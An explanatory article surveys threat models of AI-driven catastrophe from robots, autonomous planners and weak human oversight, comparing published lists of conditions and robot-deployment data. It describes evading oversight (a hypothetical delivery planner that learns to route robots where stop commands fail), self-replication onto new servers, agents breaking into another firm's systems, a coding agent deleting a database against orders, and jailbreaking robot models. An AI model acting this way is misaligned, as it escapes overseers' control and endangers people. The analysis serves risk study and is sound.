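# The ingredients of an AI-driven catastrophe: robots, autonomous decisions and weak human oversight

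## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe has ingredients?

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including its cause, the steps that lead to it and the conditions it requires. Many threat models for artificial intelligence (AI) start from something not yet invented, usually a machine far cleverer than any person. Others start from technology that companies already sell or are building, such as robots that move through warehouses and streets and software that chooses what the robots do next, overseen by a few people at a screen who can in principle step in. On this view, each of these three ingredients may be tolerable alone, but they are dangerous together. A robot that only repeats one movement is a familiar workplace hazard. A program that only makes recommendations can act only through the people who take its advice, and an inattentive supervisor matters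 little when there is little to supervise.

An ingredient is a condition that, according to a threat model, contributes to a catastrophe. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass casualties or the collapse of vital services such as power, water and hospitals. Extinction is the extreme case and needs a separate argument, because explaining how a hundred thousand people might die does not explain how the last survivors would. Researchers have published several lists of ingredients, but an argument that these could cause a catastrophe depends on how they combine, which a list alone does not show.

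The idea predates today's AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that nineteenth-century machines had only power, whereas newer ones also had some capacity for thinking and communication. He worried more about their speed than their cleverness. A machine may finish acting before its slower owner has understood what it is doing, which makes the owner's right to intervene useless. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Forty years later Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that "small, individually sensible advances" in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology add up to great power and great danger, with human extinction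 among the possible results. His essay got attention quickly, and Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, published a response that July. Joy took the essay's long passage about people drifting into dependence on machine decisions from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy's own argument relied on machines that copy themselves, so Wiener's factory example is the closer precursor of a threat model that needs no exotic invention.

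### Agents, robots and permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Embodied AI is an AI agent that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or drone. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap of two older technologies: industrial robots, which have little autonomy, and software agents, which have some autonomy but no body. They concede that the term is partly marketing and that engineers have studied robot safety for decades.

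The robot's controller has changed most. A classical industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote and can inspect. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on images, text and movement data so that a robot can interpret an order and plan its own actions. One important type, the vision-language-action model, produces movement much as a chatbot produces a sentence, by predicting the next small unit of output, except that its units stand for motions. These models make robots more flexible, but they also give attackers new ways to manipulate them. Perlo and colleagues point out that a cunningly worded instruction, or a scene staged in front of the camera, might cause such a model to produce a dangerous movement.

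An affordance is something a system is able to do because of the tools, machines or networks within its reach, while a permission is something it may do without asking a person first. A robot that carries the master key to a block of flats has the affordance of opening every door, even if its instructions tell it to knock first. A written rule can take away the robot's permission to enter, but the robot can still open the doors, so the rule protects the residents only as long as the robot follows it.

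Human oversight is people's ability to understand what a system is doing and to intervene in time. Either can fail without the other. Wiener compared a failure of understanding to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are healthy but send back no signal about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. An operator who has a working stop button but doesn't know when to press it has much the same problem.

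Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. "Pursues" here describes the system's behaviour and does not imply that it feels or wants anything.

### A delivery fleet on a hot day

A hypothetical parcel firm runs 3,000 pavement robots in one city. Each weighs about sixty kilograms, moves at walking pace and stops when something blocks its way, so a single robot can do little more than bruise someone's shin. An AI agent, the planning model, assigns the parcels and chooses the routes. In the firm's early days, a dispatcher read every plan before sending it out, and a bad plan meant a late parcel. Now the plans go straight to the robots. The manufacturer also sends new software to the whole fleet overnight. Automatic updates are common on phones, where a faulty one usually inconveniences people for a morning.

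One night an update changes the way a robot reports that it is waiting, and the planner begins to read "waiting" as "available". The next day is very hot. Shaded streets are easier on batteries, so the planner sends about four hundred robots towards the shaded lane beside the main hospital, where they queue across the ambulance entrance. Each robot stops when something is in front of it, as its makers intended. The eight people on shift see no fault reports, because no robot has a fault. When a nurse finally telephones, the operators press the remote stop, which makes things worse because the stopped robots stay in the way.

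The robots have weight and take up space, which a scheduling program by itself does not. The planner brings them to one place faster than a dispatcher could have. The update changes all of them on the same night. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or breach disables or misdirects many machines at once because they share software or parts. Weak oversight doesn't cause the queue, but it lets the queue grow for an hour. If any one of these had been missing, the day would probably have gone differently. Human couriers would have stepped aside for an ambulance. A dispatcher would have wondered why four hundred routes ended in one lane. If the manufacturer had tried the update on thirty robots first, the queue would have been short enough for a porter to clear.

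A few patients might die in this story, which is far short of a catastrophe. Getting from one lane to mass casualties requires further ingredients, and a threat model has to include them.

An account of a catastrophe's ingredients must also include what kind of ingredient each one is. A condition is necessary if the catastrophe cannot happen without it. A set of conditions is sufficient if the catastrophe follows whenever all of them hold. A contributing factor raises the probability of the catastrophe, so that P(catastrophe | factor) > P(catastrophe | no factor), but it need not be necessary or part of every sufficient set. In the example of the blocked hospital entrance, the update is not necessary, since a wrong map could have produced the same queue. Some object in the lane is necessary, and the heat is a contributing factor.

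Real disasters can be broken down in the same way, and engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram of causes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Titanic as an example. According to the paper, the ship could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got the passengers safely to New York. The fifth ruptured compartment and the shortage of lifeboats therefore belong to one sufficient set, since neither alone would have killed well over half of the passengers. The paper's account of the space shuttle Challenger better illustrates a contributing factor. A rubber seal failed on an unusually cold morning, after engineers had warned about it, and political pressure to fly 24 missions a year had contributed to the decision to launch.

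Pressure of that kind can also produce several ingredients at once. Competition between delivery firms, for example, can lead them to buy robots, automate planning and cut night-shift staff. Ingredients with a shared cause occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities will underestimate the chance of getting them all.

### What it means to lose control

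Most of these threat models involve loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, temporarily or permanently. Chin and colleagues object that writers explain how people might lose control but seldom say what control is. They cite two accounts that leave control undefined. Somani and colleagues say control is lost when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by its severity and persistence. The omission matters because writers tend to imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing control of what happens to us, without showing the steps between.

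Their own definition of control requires that people can choose goals that they could plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and that they can then reach those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player does not control winning, because a win would be luck. They also express control as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it (staff, machines, rules) and returns yes or no. Someone is in control of g if they have some s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The same person may not be in control of another goal h, even where h is part of g. The parcel firm can control whether it delivers within the day without controlling where its robots stand at noon. It therefore always makes sense to ask both who is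 in control and at what level.

Control has four requirements, and it can fail if any one of them is not met. People must be able to set goals and change them as circumstances change. They need a control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. On the hot day, the loop broke at the sensing stage because the screen showed faults when the problem was a queue. People also need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to respond to whatever situations arise. Eight operators can rescue one stuck robot but not four hundred. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, though they need not be identical. Chin and colleagues count two goals as aligned if working towards one helps the other, and as misaligned if it puts the other at risk. In their running example of a delivery company with human drivers, a driver may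 dislike the company's plans and still be aligned with it as long as the parcels arrive, but a driver who steals the truck is misaligned.

The thief has gained the control that the company lost. If an earthquake kept most of the company's drivers off the road, the company would also lose control, but no one would gain it. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can likewise lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and that AI systems far below superhuman ability are enough to cause this. This is the paper's most useful point about ingredients because it removes one that many readers assume is necessary, an AI system able to take charge.

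The definition, though, lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", and it covers a broken thermostat and a missed flight as well as a runaway weapon. The paper accepts this, and says that losing control need not do any harm and is often temporary. To judge the danger of losing control in this broad sense, we therefore also need to know which goal is affected and whether people can regain control. The older, narrower meaning is enough for asking whether operators can still stop a particular fleet, and "losing control" usually has that meaning in what follows.

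### Accident, misuse and an AI's own aims

The same robots, planner and updates can cause harm in three ways. One is by accident, as with the queue at the hospital, which nobody wanted and no part of the system was working towards. Perlo and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table and, more seriously, a swarm of robots that runs people over while trying to free itself from a jam.

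Now suppose that a criminal steals the credentials the manufacturer uses to send out updates, then deliberately blocks the hospital. This is misuse, and it requires no misalignment, because the harm can come from machines obeying perfectly. Misuse doesn't always require stolen credentials either. According to Perlo and colleagues, commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants inherit language models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.

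The third route is an AI pursuing aims of its own. Suppose developers trained the planner to maximise on-time deliveries, and every remote stop lowered its score. Versions of the planner that happened to favour streets with poor radio reception, where the stop command does not arrive, scored slightly better, so training strengthened the habit. Nobody wrote or asked for this rule. When the operators improve reception in one street, the planner shifts its routes to another.

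Authors draw these distinctions differently. Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into malicious and accidental, and count misaligned behaviour as accidental, alongside hardware faults. Chin and colleagues report a common division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which are roughly those that arise from how markets and institutions adopt AI, with no single culprit. The two-way split may be enough for a court deciding intent, but in a threat model it hides the different ways faults and misaligned behaviour respond to safeguards. Trying each update on thirty robots first would very likely have caught the faulty status report. A thief who knew about the trial could hold back the harmful instructions until it was over. The planner might also pass, because thirty robots seldom get in anyone's way and the operators would hardly ever have reason to stop one.

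## Which lists of ingredients have been proposed?

Most lists of ingredients were written in reply to someone, which is partly why they differ. *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, by the futurist David Wood (2023), answers people who dismiss the whole worry because one of its premises looks shaky. They argue, for instance, that computer chips may stop improving at their old pace, or that chatbots may not really understand what they write. Wood replied with the fewest conditions that he thought could still produce a catastrophe. He wrote "software" instead of "AI" because nobody doubts that software exists and sometimes does harm.

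He lists five conditions. First, the software can influence events in the real world, if only by putting psychological pressure on people. Second, it has direct or indirect access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people. Third, it operates in ways that people may fail to understand or anticipate. Fourth, it can anticipate what people will do and carry out countermeasures. Fifth, it acts quickly or stealthily enough to do catastrophic damage before anyone can switch it off or reconfigure it. The software need not be sentient, and its abilities need not improve suddenly. As evidence that software already reaches physical machinery, he points to Stuxnet, a worm that made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities destroy themselves, and to WannaCry, malware that disabled hospital equipment around the world in 2017.

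The list may not need the condition that the software can anticipate what people will do. A reader, Nikos Helios, commented that software could do without this ability if it launched fifty harmful plans at once and people failed to stop one or two. The incident with the parcel robots outside the hospital is a small example that supports his point, because the planner anticipated nothing and the operators' stop command still made matters worse.

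More seriously, the list is also too short. All five conditions concern what the software can do, and software could meet them for years without hurting anyone. Something has to start the harm, whether a bug, an instruction or an aim of the system's own. Wood partly recognises this when he sets out the claims that would answer his argument. Dismissers could argue that the constraints on such software will be utterly reliable, that people will always understand it, that it will never predict people well enough to outmanoeuvre them, or that it will decide by itself to spare people serious harm. The last claim is about the software's aims, which none of his conditions mentions.

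*The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, by the blogger Linch (2026), focuses on the goals of AI systems. Linch argues first that technology companies are building AI that will outperform people at almost all tasks of economic or military importance. Second, many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. Third, developers cannot specify what goals the systems will have or verify how they will behave, because they train them instead of programming them line by line. Linch concludes that this can end very badly. An AI might kill people to keep them from interfering or from building a rival, or it might do so incidentally, for example by cooling the planet so that data centres run more efficiently.

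None of the four headline steps mentions robots, but in explaining the step about goals, Linch predicts that these systems will control robots and other machines, then sets that half of the claim aside in a footnote. The supporting argument is mostly about incentives. An army will often prefer a drone that plans and strikes by itself to one that waits for a slow human, and a factory owner will prefer an AI that runs the plant to one that gives advice. These incentives explain why people would want such systems much better than they explain whether people will get them, or how an AI with different aims would acquire the means to kill everyone. Linch says none of the premises is exotic, but the argument assumes an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, which is much more than Wood assumes.

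### A powerful and reckless owner

In July 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed eleven conditions for an AI-driven catastrophe in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Nine of the conditions describe a person. Five of these concern the person's reach: power across the planet, influence over the world's information, devoted followers, leverage over governments, and "physical boots on the ground" in much of the world. Another is a desire for military contracts. The other three are impulsivity, disregard for norms, and malice or at least reckless indifference towards humanity. The remaining two conditions concern the AI. Somebody must have given it massive power, though it need not be very smart, and must have incomplete or poor control over it.

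The person Marcus had in mind was Elon Musk. That May, on a podcast, Marcus had called extinction by AI very unlikely, because people are resourceful and too genetically and geographically diverse for all of them to die. He changed his estimate in the days after 9 July, when Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot Grok 4. Musk said at the launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it were not, he would like to be alive to see it happen. Meanwhile, Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text. xAI blamed a few small changes, and Marcus inferred from this explanation that the company was controlling its model by trial and error. He was also worried by Musk's ambition to build tens of billions of robots and by a newspaper report that the US Defense Department had begun to use Grok. His list does not include robots, but he says later in the essay that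 a badly built AI in charge of a worldwide fleet of them could go horribly wrong.

His estimate for extinction rose to "maybe 3%", but he gave several reasons for keeping it low. He put the chance of Musk deploying a billion robots this decade near zero, and not much higher in the next. He also thought that Musk's political influence was shrinking and that Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination. People might remove language models from military systems or find better alignment methods, and Musk might return to his earlier caution.

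The 3% is a judgement with no calculation behind it. Marcus believes that a person who fits the description already exists. If he is right, most of the eleven conditions already hold, and by his own estimate they are still far from sufficient. The list omits most of the physical story, including how the robots would become numerous enough and what would lead them to kill. Marcus claims only that something like these conditions might be needed, not that every one is necessary. A cautious board of directors with no followers could also lose control of a badly built AI.

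The list is more useful for explaining why the ingredients occur together. An owner who buys the robots, chooses the AI and sets the budget for supervision can make all three dangerous by being careless once. Marcus acknowledges that this owner could be someone other than Musk.

### Capabilities, propensity and environment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains almost nothing about individual owners. It defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the AI would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and deployment in an environment that gives it the opportunity.

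The capabilities include acting and planning autonomously, deceiving people, inferring their beliefs and motives, and persuading them. A system might also need situational awareness (for example, knowing that someone is testing it) and the ability to evade monitoring and to copy and maintain itself on other computers. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough, and at what level. A harmful propensity can come from training that instils an unintended goal, or from a person who tells the AI to undermine control. The relevant features of the environment are how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot could not.

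According to the report, published in February 2026, current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it treated as its own code to new servers, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Some of this evidence was already ageing, since the chart of replication skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were then about a year old or older.

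In July 2026, during an internal test, AI agents at the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which examined the incident. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he names nearly the same three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

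His statement and the February verdict conflict less than they seem to. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts as loss of control any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, whether or not they can easily recover. The July incident shows that the three conditions can occur together outside a laboratory. Because people stopped the agents, it also shows that having all three is not enough to cause the severe and lasting loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. How strongly each condition holds also matters. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

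The panel's default explanation for the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is a fault in the environment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the underlying brief as saying that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response failed at once. The panel is more concerned that training may lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The brief explains that this would be harder to fix, because an AI that errs through ignorance improves as it becomes more competent, while greater competence may make an AI with a bad goal worse.

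The evidence for the individual capabilities is weaker than a list of them suggests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties taken from published threat models. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which means that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that loss of control is improbable. They graded situational awareness "weakly implausible", because the best-designed study counted against it and others could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, says that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests.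 Uuk and colleagues warn that their grade for situational awareness depends heavily on how strictly the studies are scored, and the models studied date from mid-2025 at the latest.

They also describe the eight properties as necessary for loss of control in one place and as contributing to it in another. The second description is easier to defend, because an AI that copies itself across the internet might be very hard to stop even if it could not persuade anybody.

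### Limits on what a system can reach

Researchers have not agreed which capabilities are necessary for loss of control, which smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is for policymakers who cannot wait for researchers to settle these questions. It therefore concentrates on what surrounds the AI, because people can change that now.

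Stix and colleagues begin by grading loss of control. They searched 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and could put an economic cost on only 12, from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. They call the mildest grade Deviation, set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion in damage, and do not count it as loss of control. An example is the coding system that wiped a production database after a user had told it to change nothing. None of the 12 scenarios falls in this grade. Eight are Bounded, meaning people can contain the damage, though perhaps at great cost. The other four are Strict, meaning permanent and of maximum severity, and all end in human extinction.

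The grades are supposed to combine severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, with persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a harm that is moderate and permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes such futures, in which people become marginal and can never regain control, but do not die out. These futures are not Bounded, since nobody can end them, and they do not fit well under Strict, whose main example is extinction. Stix and colleagues excluded the disempowerment of humanity from their scope and list cases where severity and persistence do not match as a subject for further research.

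Stix and colleagues propose limiting an AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions. A deployment context is a particular job in a particular setting. An AI that transliterates old documents for an army carries a different risk from one that works in the army's targeting system. Deployers should ask whether the job requires each affordance and what else it would make possible, and they should grant no wider permissions than the job requires. They should also consider whether a future AI could talk a poorly informed user into granting it more affordances or permissions. Stix and colleagues would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

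A limit of this kind works even when nobody knows what caused the failure. If the parcel firm had made it impossible for its planner to send more than twenty robots into one street, the ambulance entrance would have stayed passable whether the bad plan came from a faulty update, a thief or behaviour the planner had learned in training.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last, because a less restricted AI is more useful and competitors will be using one. They expect society to reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a highly capable AI has, or could get for itself, everything it needs to cause loss of control. Only a catalyst is then missing. It can be misalignment, or it can be a pure malfunction, such as the rare string of characters that made older language models give an unrelated answer. As a fault tree, the argument is:

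loss of control = state of vulnerability AND (misalignment OR pure malfunction)

Solving misalignment would remove only one of the two catalysts. Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment in a state of vulnerability carries some chance of disaster and that most of the paths they map end in loss of control. But the playbook doesn't estimate how likely each path is, so counting the paths doesn't show how likely loss of control is. If each deployment carried an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n deployments would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand and a thousand deployments, that is about 63%. But p could fall over time, and the total would then depend on how fast safeguards improve. If they cut the risk of the nth deployment to 0.001/n, the total would still approach 100% as deployments continued, but at 0.001/n² it would never reach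 0.2%. The argument therefore supports maintaining safeguards indefinitely but gives little reason to predict that they will fail.

### Where the lists conflict

All these authors assume an AI that can affect the world and people who fail to stop it in time, but they disagree about how capable the AI must be. Linch requires superhuman ability, while Marcus thinks a fairly stupid system is sufficient if somebody gives it enough power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) takes a position between them. It lists six conditions that must all hold for a fast catastrophe, one that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks. In one of the links, a system whose control C and knowledge K are both at or above their thresholds later reaches catastrophic competence P (C(t₂) ≥ C* and K(t₂) ≥ K* ⇒ P(t₃) ≥ P*). If the system knows enough but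 controls too little, this link does not apply, so limiting control can help even when nobody can limit intelligence.

The lists disagree more sharply about aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires a harmful propensity, while the playbook by Stix and colleagues requires only a malfunction. Scope partly explains the difference. The report's section on loss of control covers only AI that actively undermines oversight, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes people passively ceding control. People can hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, even if the AI is not misaligned. Misuse is a problem for the playbook's requirement, because a thief who sends harmful orders to an obedient fleet takes control from its owner without any malfunction.

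Only Marcus lists human recklessness as a separate condition. The other lists either omit it or treat it as competitive pressure on developers and deployers. No list requires robots. Wood comes closest by requiring physical mechanisms, but a power grid or a laboratory that makes pathogens would also meet that requirement. Two further lists have narrower purposes. The research institute RAND gives four requirements for human extinction, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a chain of premises about AI that seeks power.

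| List | Capability | Aims | Physical means | Permissions | Oversight | Human recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Anticipates people and counters them | Not a condition | Access to mechanisms that can seriously harm people | Not separate from access | People fail to understand the system or stop it in time | Not a condition |
| Marcus | Massive power, not necessarily high intelligence | The owner's malice or indifference, not the AI's | "Boots on the ground"; robots only in the surrounding essay | Implied by the AI's power | Incomplete or poor control | Central |
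| Stix and colleagues | High, but at no agreed level | Misalignment, or a malfunction instead | Affordances, physical or digital | Central | Monitoring and control can hold off the harm | Competitive pressure and wrong assumptions |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A range of advanced capabilities | Harmful propensity, from training or instruction | Access to critical systems | Part of the environment | The AI must be able to evade it | Pressure to spend less on safeguards |
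| Linch | Superhuman at almost all important tasks | Goals that differ from people's | Robots in the explanation, not in the four steps | Not a condition | Nobody can specify or verify the goals | Mentioned only as corner-cutting under competition |

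## What can robots do today, and how many are there?

About five million industrial robots now work in factories, more than double the number seven years ago, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are bolted to the floor. The typical one is an arm that repeatedly sprays car bodies or assembles circuit boards. Such an arm is strong enough to kill, so it meets Wood's condition of access to dangerous machinery, but it can only hurt someone within its reach.

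Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' annual survey, as reported in Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*. China installed 354,000, or 59% of them. The United States came second with about 38,500, followed by Japan with 36,219 and South Korea with 30,000. The federation, an industry body in Frankfurt, expects installations to reach 806,000 a year by 2029.

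Professional service robots, many of which move around, sell in smaller numbers than factory robots, though their sales are growing faster. Companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of a federation press release. Nearly half of them carry goods, mostly in warehouses and on delivery routes. Others guide visitors or clean floors. Robotaxis exist in much smaller numbers. A safety recall in December 2025 by Waymo, the best-known American operator, covered just over 3,000 vehicles, and the fleet has probably grown since. Civilian drones are far more common, with hundreds of thousands registered in the United States alone, but they are mostly light and people fly most of them by remote control. (Armed drones are a separate matter.)

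### Counting humanoids

Humanoids get most of the attention, but estimates of how many there are differ. Of four counts for the first half of 2026, the lowest comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The highest is a claim by Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body, reported in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Two other research firms, Counterpoint and IDC, give counts between these. Counterpoint's appears in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, and IDC's appears in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).

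| Counted by | Reported by | Shipped worldwide, January to June 2026 | Chinese share | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | WAM | About 19,100 | Over 97% | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | The Standard | Over 22,000 | At least 86% | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Gasgoo | Nearly 25,000 | About 78% | Over 8,600 | No figure |
| Zhang Feng | Liao | Over 40,000 from China alone | 97% | No figure | No figure |

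Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot, the market leader, also sells models with a human-looking torso on wheels, and its rival Unitree has complained for months that these should not count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The federation counted only robots over 140 centimetres tall that firms bought for professional use, and put sales for 2025 at about 7,000. Unitree's G1, the most widely shipped model, is about 130 centimetres tall and would not qualify. The consultancy Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoids for the same year, with the American makers Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics at between 150 and 500 each, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

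For a threat model, how the robots are used matters more than whether there are 19,000 or 40,000 of them. Counterpoint found that a third of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment and another 27% into research or producing training data. Manufacturing took 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots, which is less than 1% of the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories install in half a year. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments, but "commercial" could well include entertainment, such as dancing at trade fairs. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, gave a description closer to Counterpoint's, saying that many buyers wanted the robots to generate data and that carmakers were trying them in single or double digits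 per plant.

Even so, growth is fast. Forecasts for all of 2026 range from just over 50,000 humanoids (Counterpoint) to 90,000 (Bank of America), and Bank of America expects 1.2 million a year by 2030. Even if that forecast is right, humanoids will only just have overtaken factory arms in annual sales by then.

### From a spoken order to a movement

It is easier to establish how robots have changed in the way they work than how many there are. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The system uses one model to plan and another to move the robot. In a demonstration, someone tells Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, to put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf.

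The planning model receives the words together with the camera images. It identifies the watering can and the intended bin, then breaks the order into steps: walk to the table, pick up the can, carry it to the shelves, put it down. It passes each step to the second model, a vision-language-action model of the kind described earlier, which converts images and words into commands for the motors. The planner monitors progress and issues the next step when one succeeds. If a step fails, it can try again. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an earlier version that could already write out its reasoning in ordinary language before moving. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the current planner can also call other software, including web search and any function a user defines. Each function adds a new affordance without any change to the robot's hardware.

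Apollo differs from a conventional industrial robot mainly in that nobody programmed the path its arm takes to the shelf. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that industrial safety standards were developed for machines whose paths engineers could map. If you know everywhere an arm can go, a cage or a laser tripwire is enough to keep people out of its way. That doesn't work for a robot that plans its movements after receiving an order, in a kitchen its makers have never seen. The same movement can also be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings, since tilting a kettle could fill a mug or scald a child underneath it.

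DeepMind relies partly on AI to make its robots safe. Its planner can detect that somebody has come too close and trigger a stop, and the company tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. Parada says these measures work alongside traditional physical safeguards. Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, would rely on the physical safeguards, because they still work when the model has misread its surroundings.

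### What the tests show

DeepMind's published success rates are much less impressive than its videos. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists them by task. With one type of hand, the robot Apollo picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, off a table in 68.4% and off the floor in 45.7%. With a more dexterous five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it closed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. A pair of fixed arms with simple two-fingered grippers did better, reaching 89.6% on precise insertion.

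These are a company's tests of its own product, and they are already slightly out of date. On 10 November DeepMind announced a successor that it calls more dexterous and reliable, in Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. They still give a rough idea of what a robot can do over a longer job. Suppose it must pick five toys off the floor, with a chance p = 0.457 of success at each attempt and up to k attempts per toy. If the attempts are independent, the chance of clearing all five is

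P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)⁵

With one attempt per toy, P is about 2%. It rises to 17% with two attempts and 42% with three. Noticing a failure and retrying therefore matters at least as much as succeeding the first time. This helps explain how a system with mediocre grasping can complete tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, as DeepMind says its new system can. Retrying doesn't help if the first failure breaks the cup or burns somebody.

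The planner often misjudges how far along a task is. When DeepMind asked it to choose among five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, it was right 57.4% of the time. It was much better at spotting the moment when an action should stop or was complete (91.3%), with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That error is fine for tidying a room, but an arm swinging at one metre per second covers nearly a metre in that time.

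Commercial users need far more reliable robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) observe in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and getting 99% of them right will make 100 mistakes a day. They call today's versatile AI robots "glitchy". DeepMind credits Brady, among others, for Gemini Robotics 2, so this criticism does not come from opponents of the technology.

The most famous robot performance of 2026 was a half-marathon in Beijing, which a humanoid ran in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour. That was almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, and the best robot of 2025 had needed over two and a half hours. Barez notes that the race was made easier by a track mapped in advance, a separate lane for the robot and a support crew following in case something broke. The result is good evidence about motors, balance and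 legs, but very weak evidence about whether the same robot could find a watering can. If a robot has poor judgement, being fast arguably makes it more dangerous to people on a pavement.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks the weakness in robots' hands will last. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, was aimed at companies that planned to teach humanoids manual work by showing them videos of people doing it. He argued that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, and a person with numbed fingertips takes several times as long to pick up and strike a match, even with perfect eyesight. A video doesn't record touch, so it doesn't show how hard someone pressed while tightening a screw.

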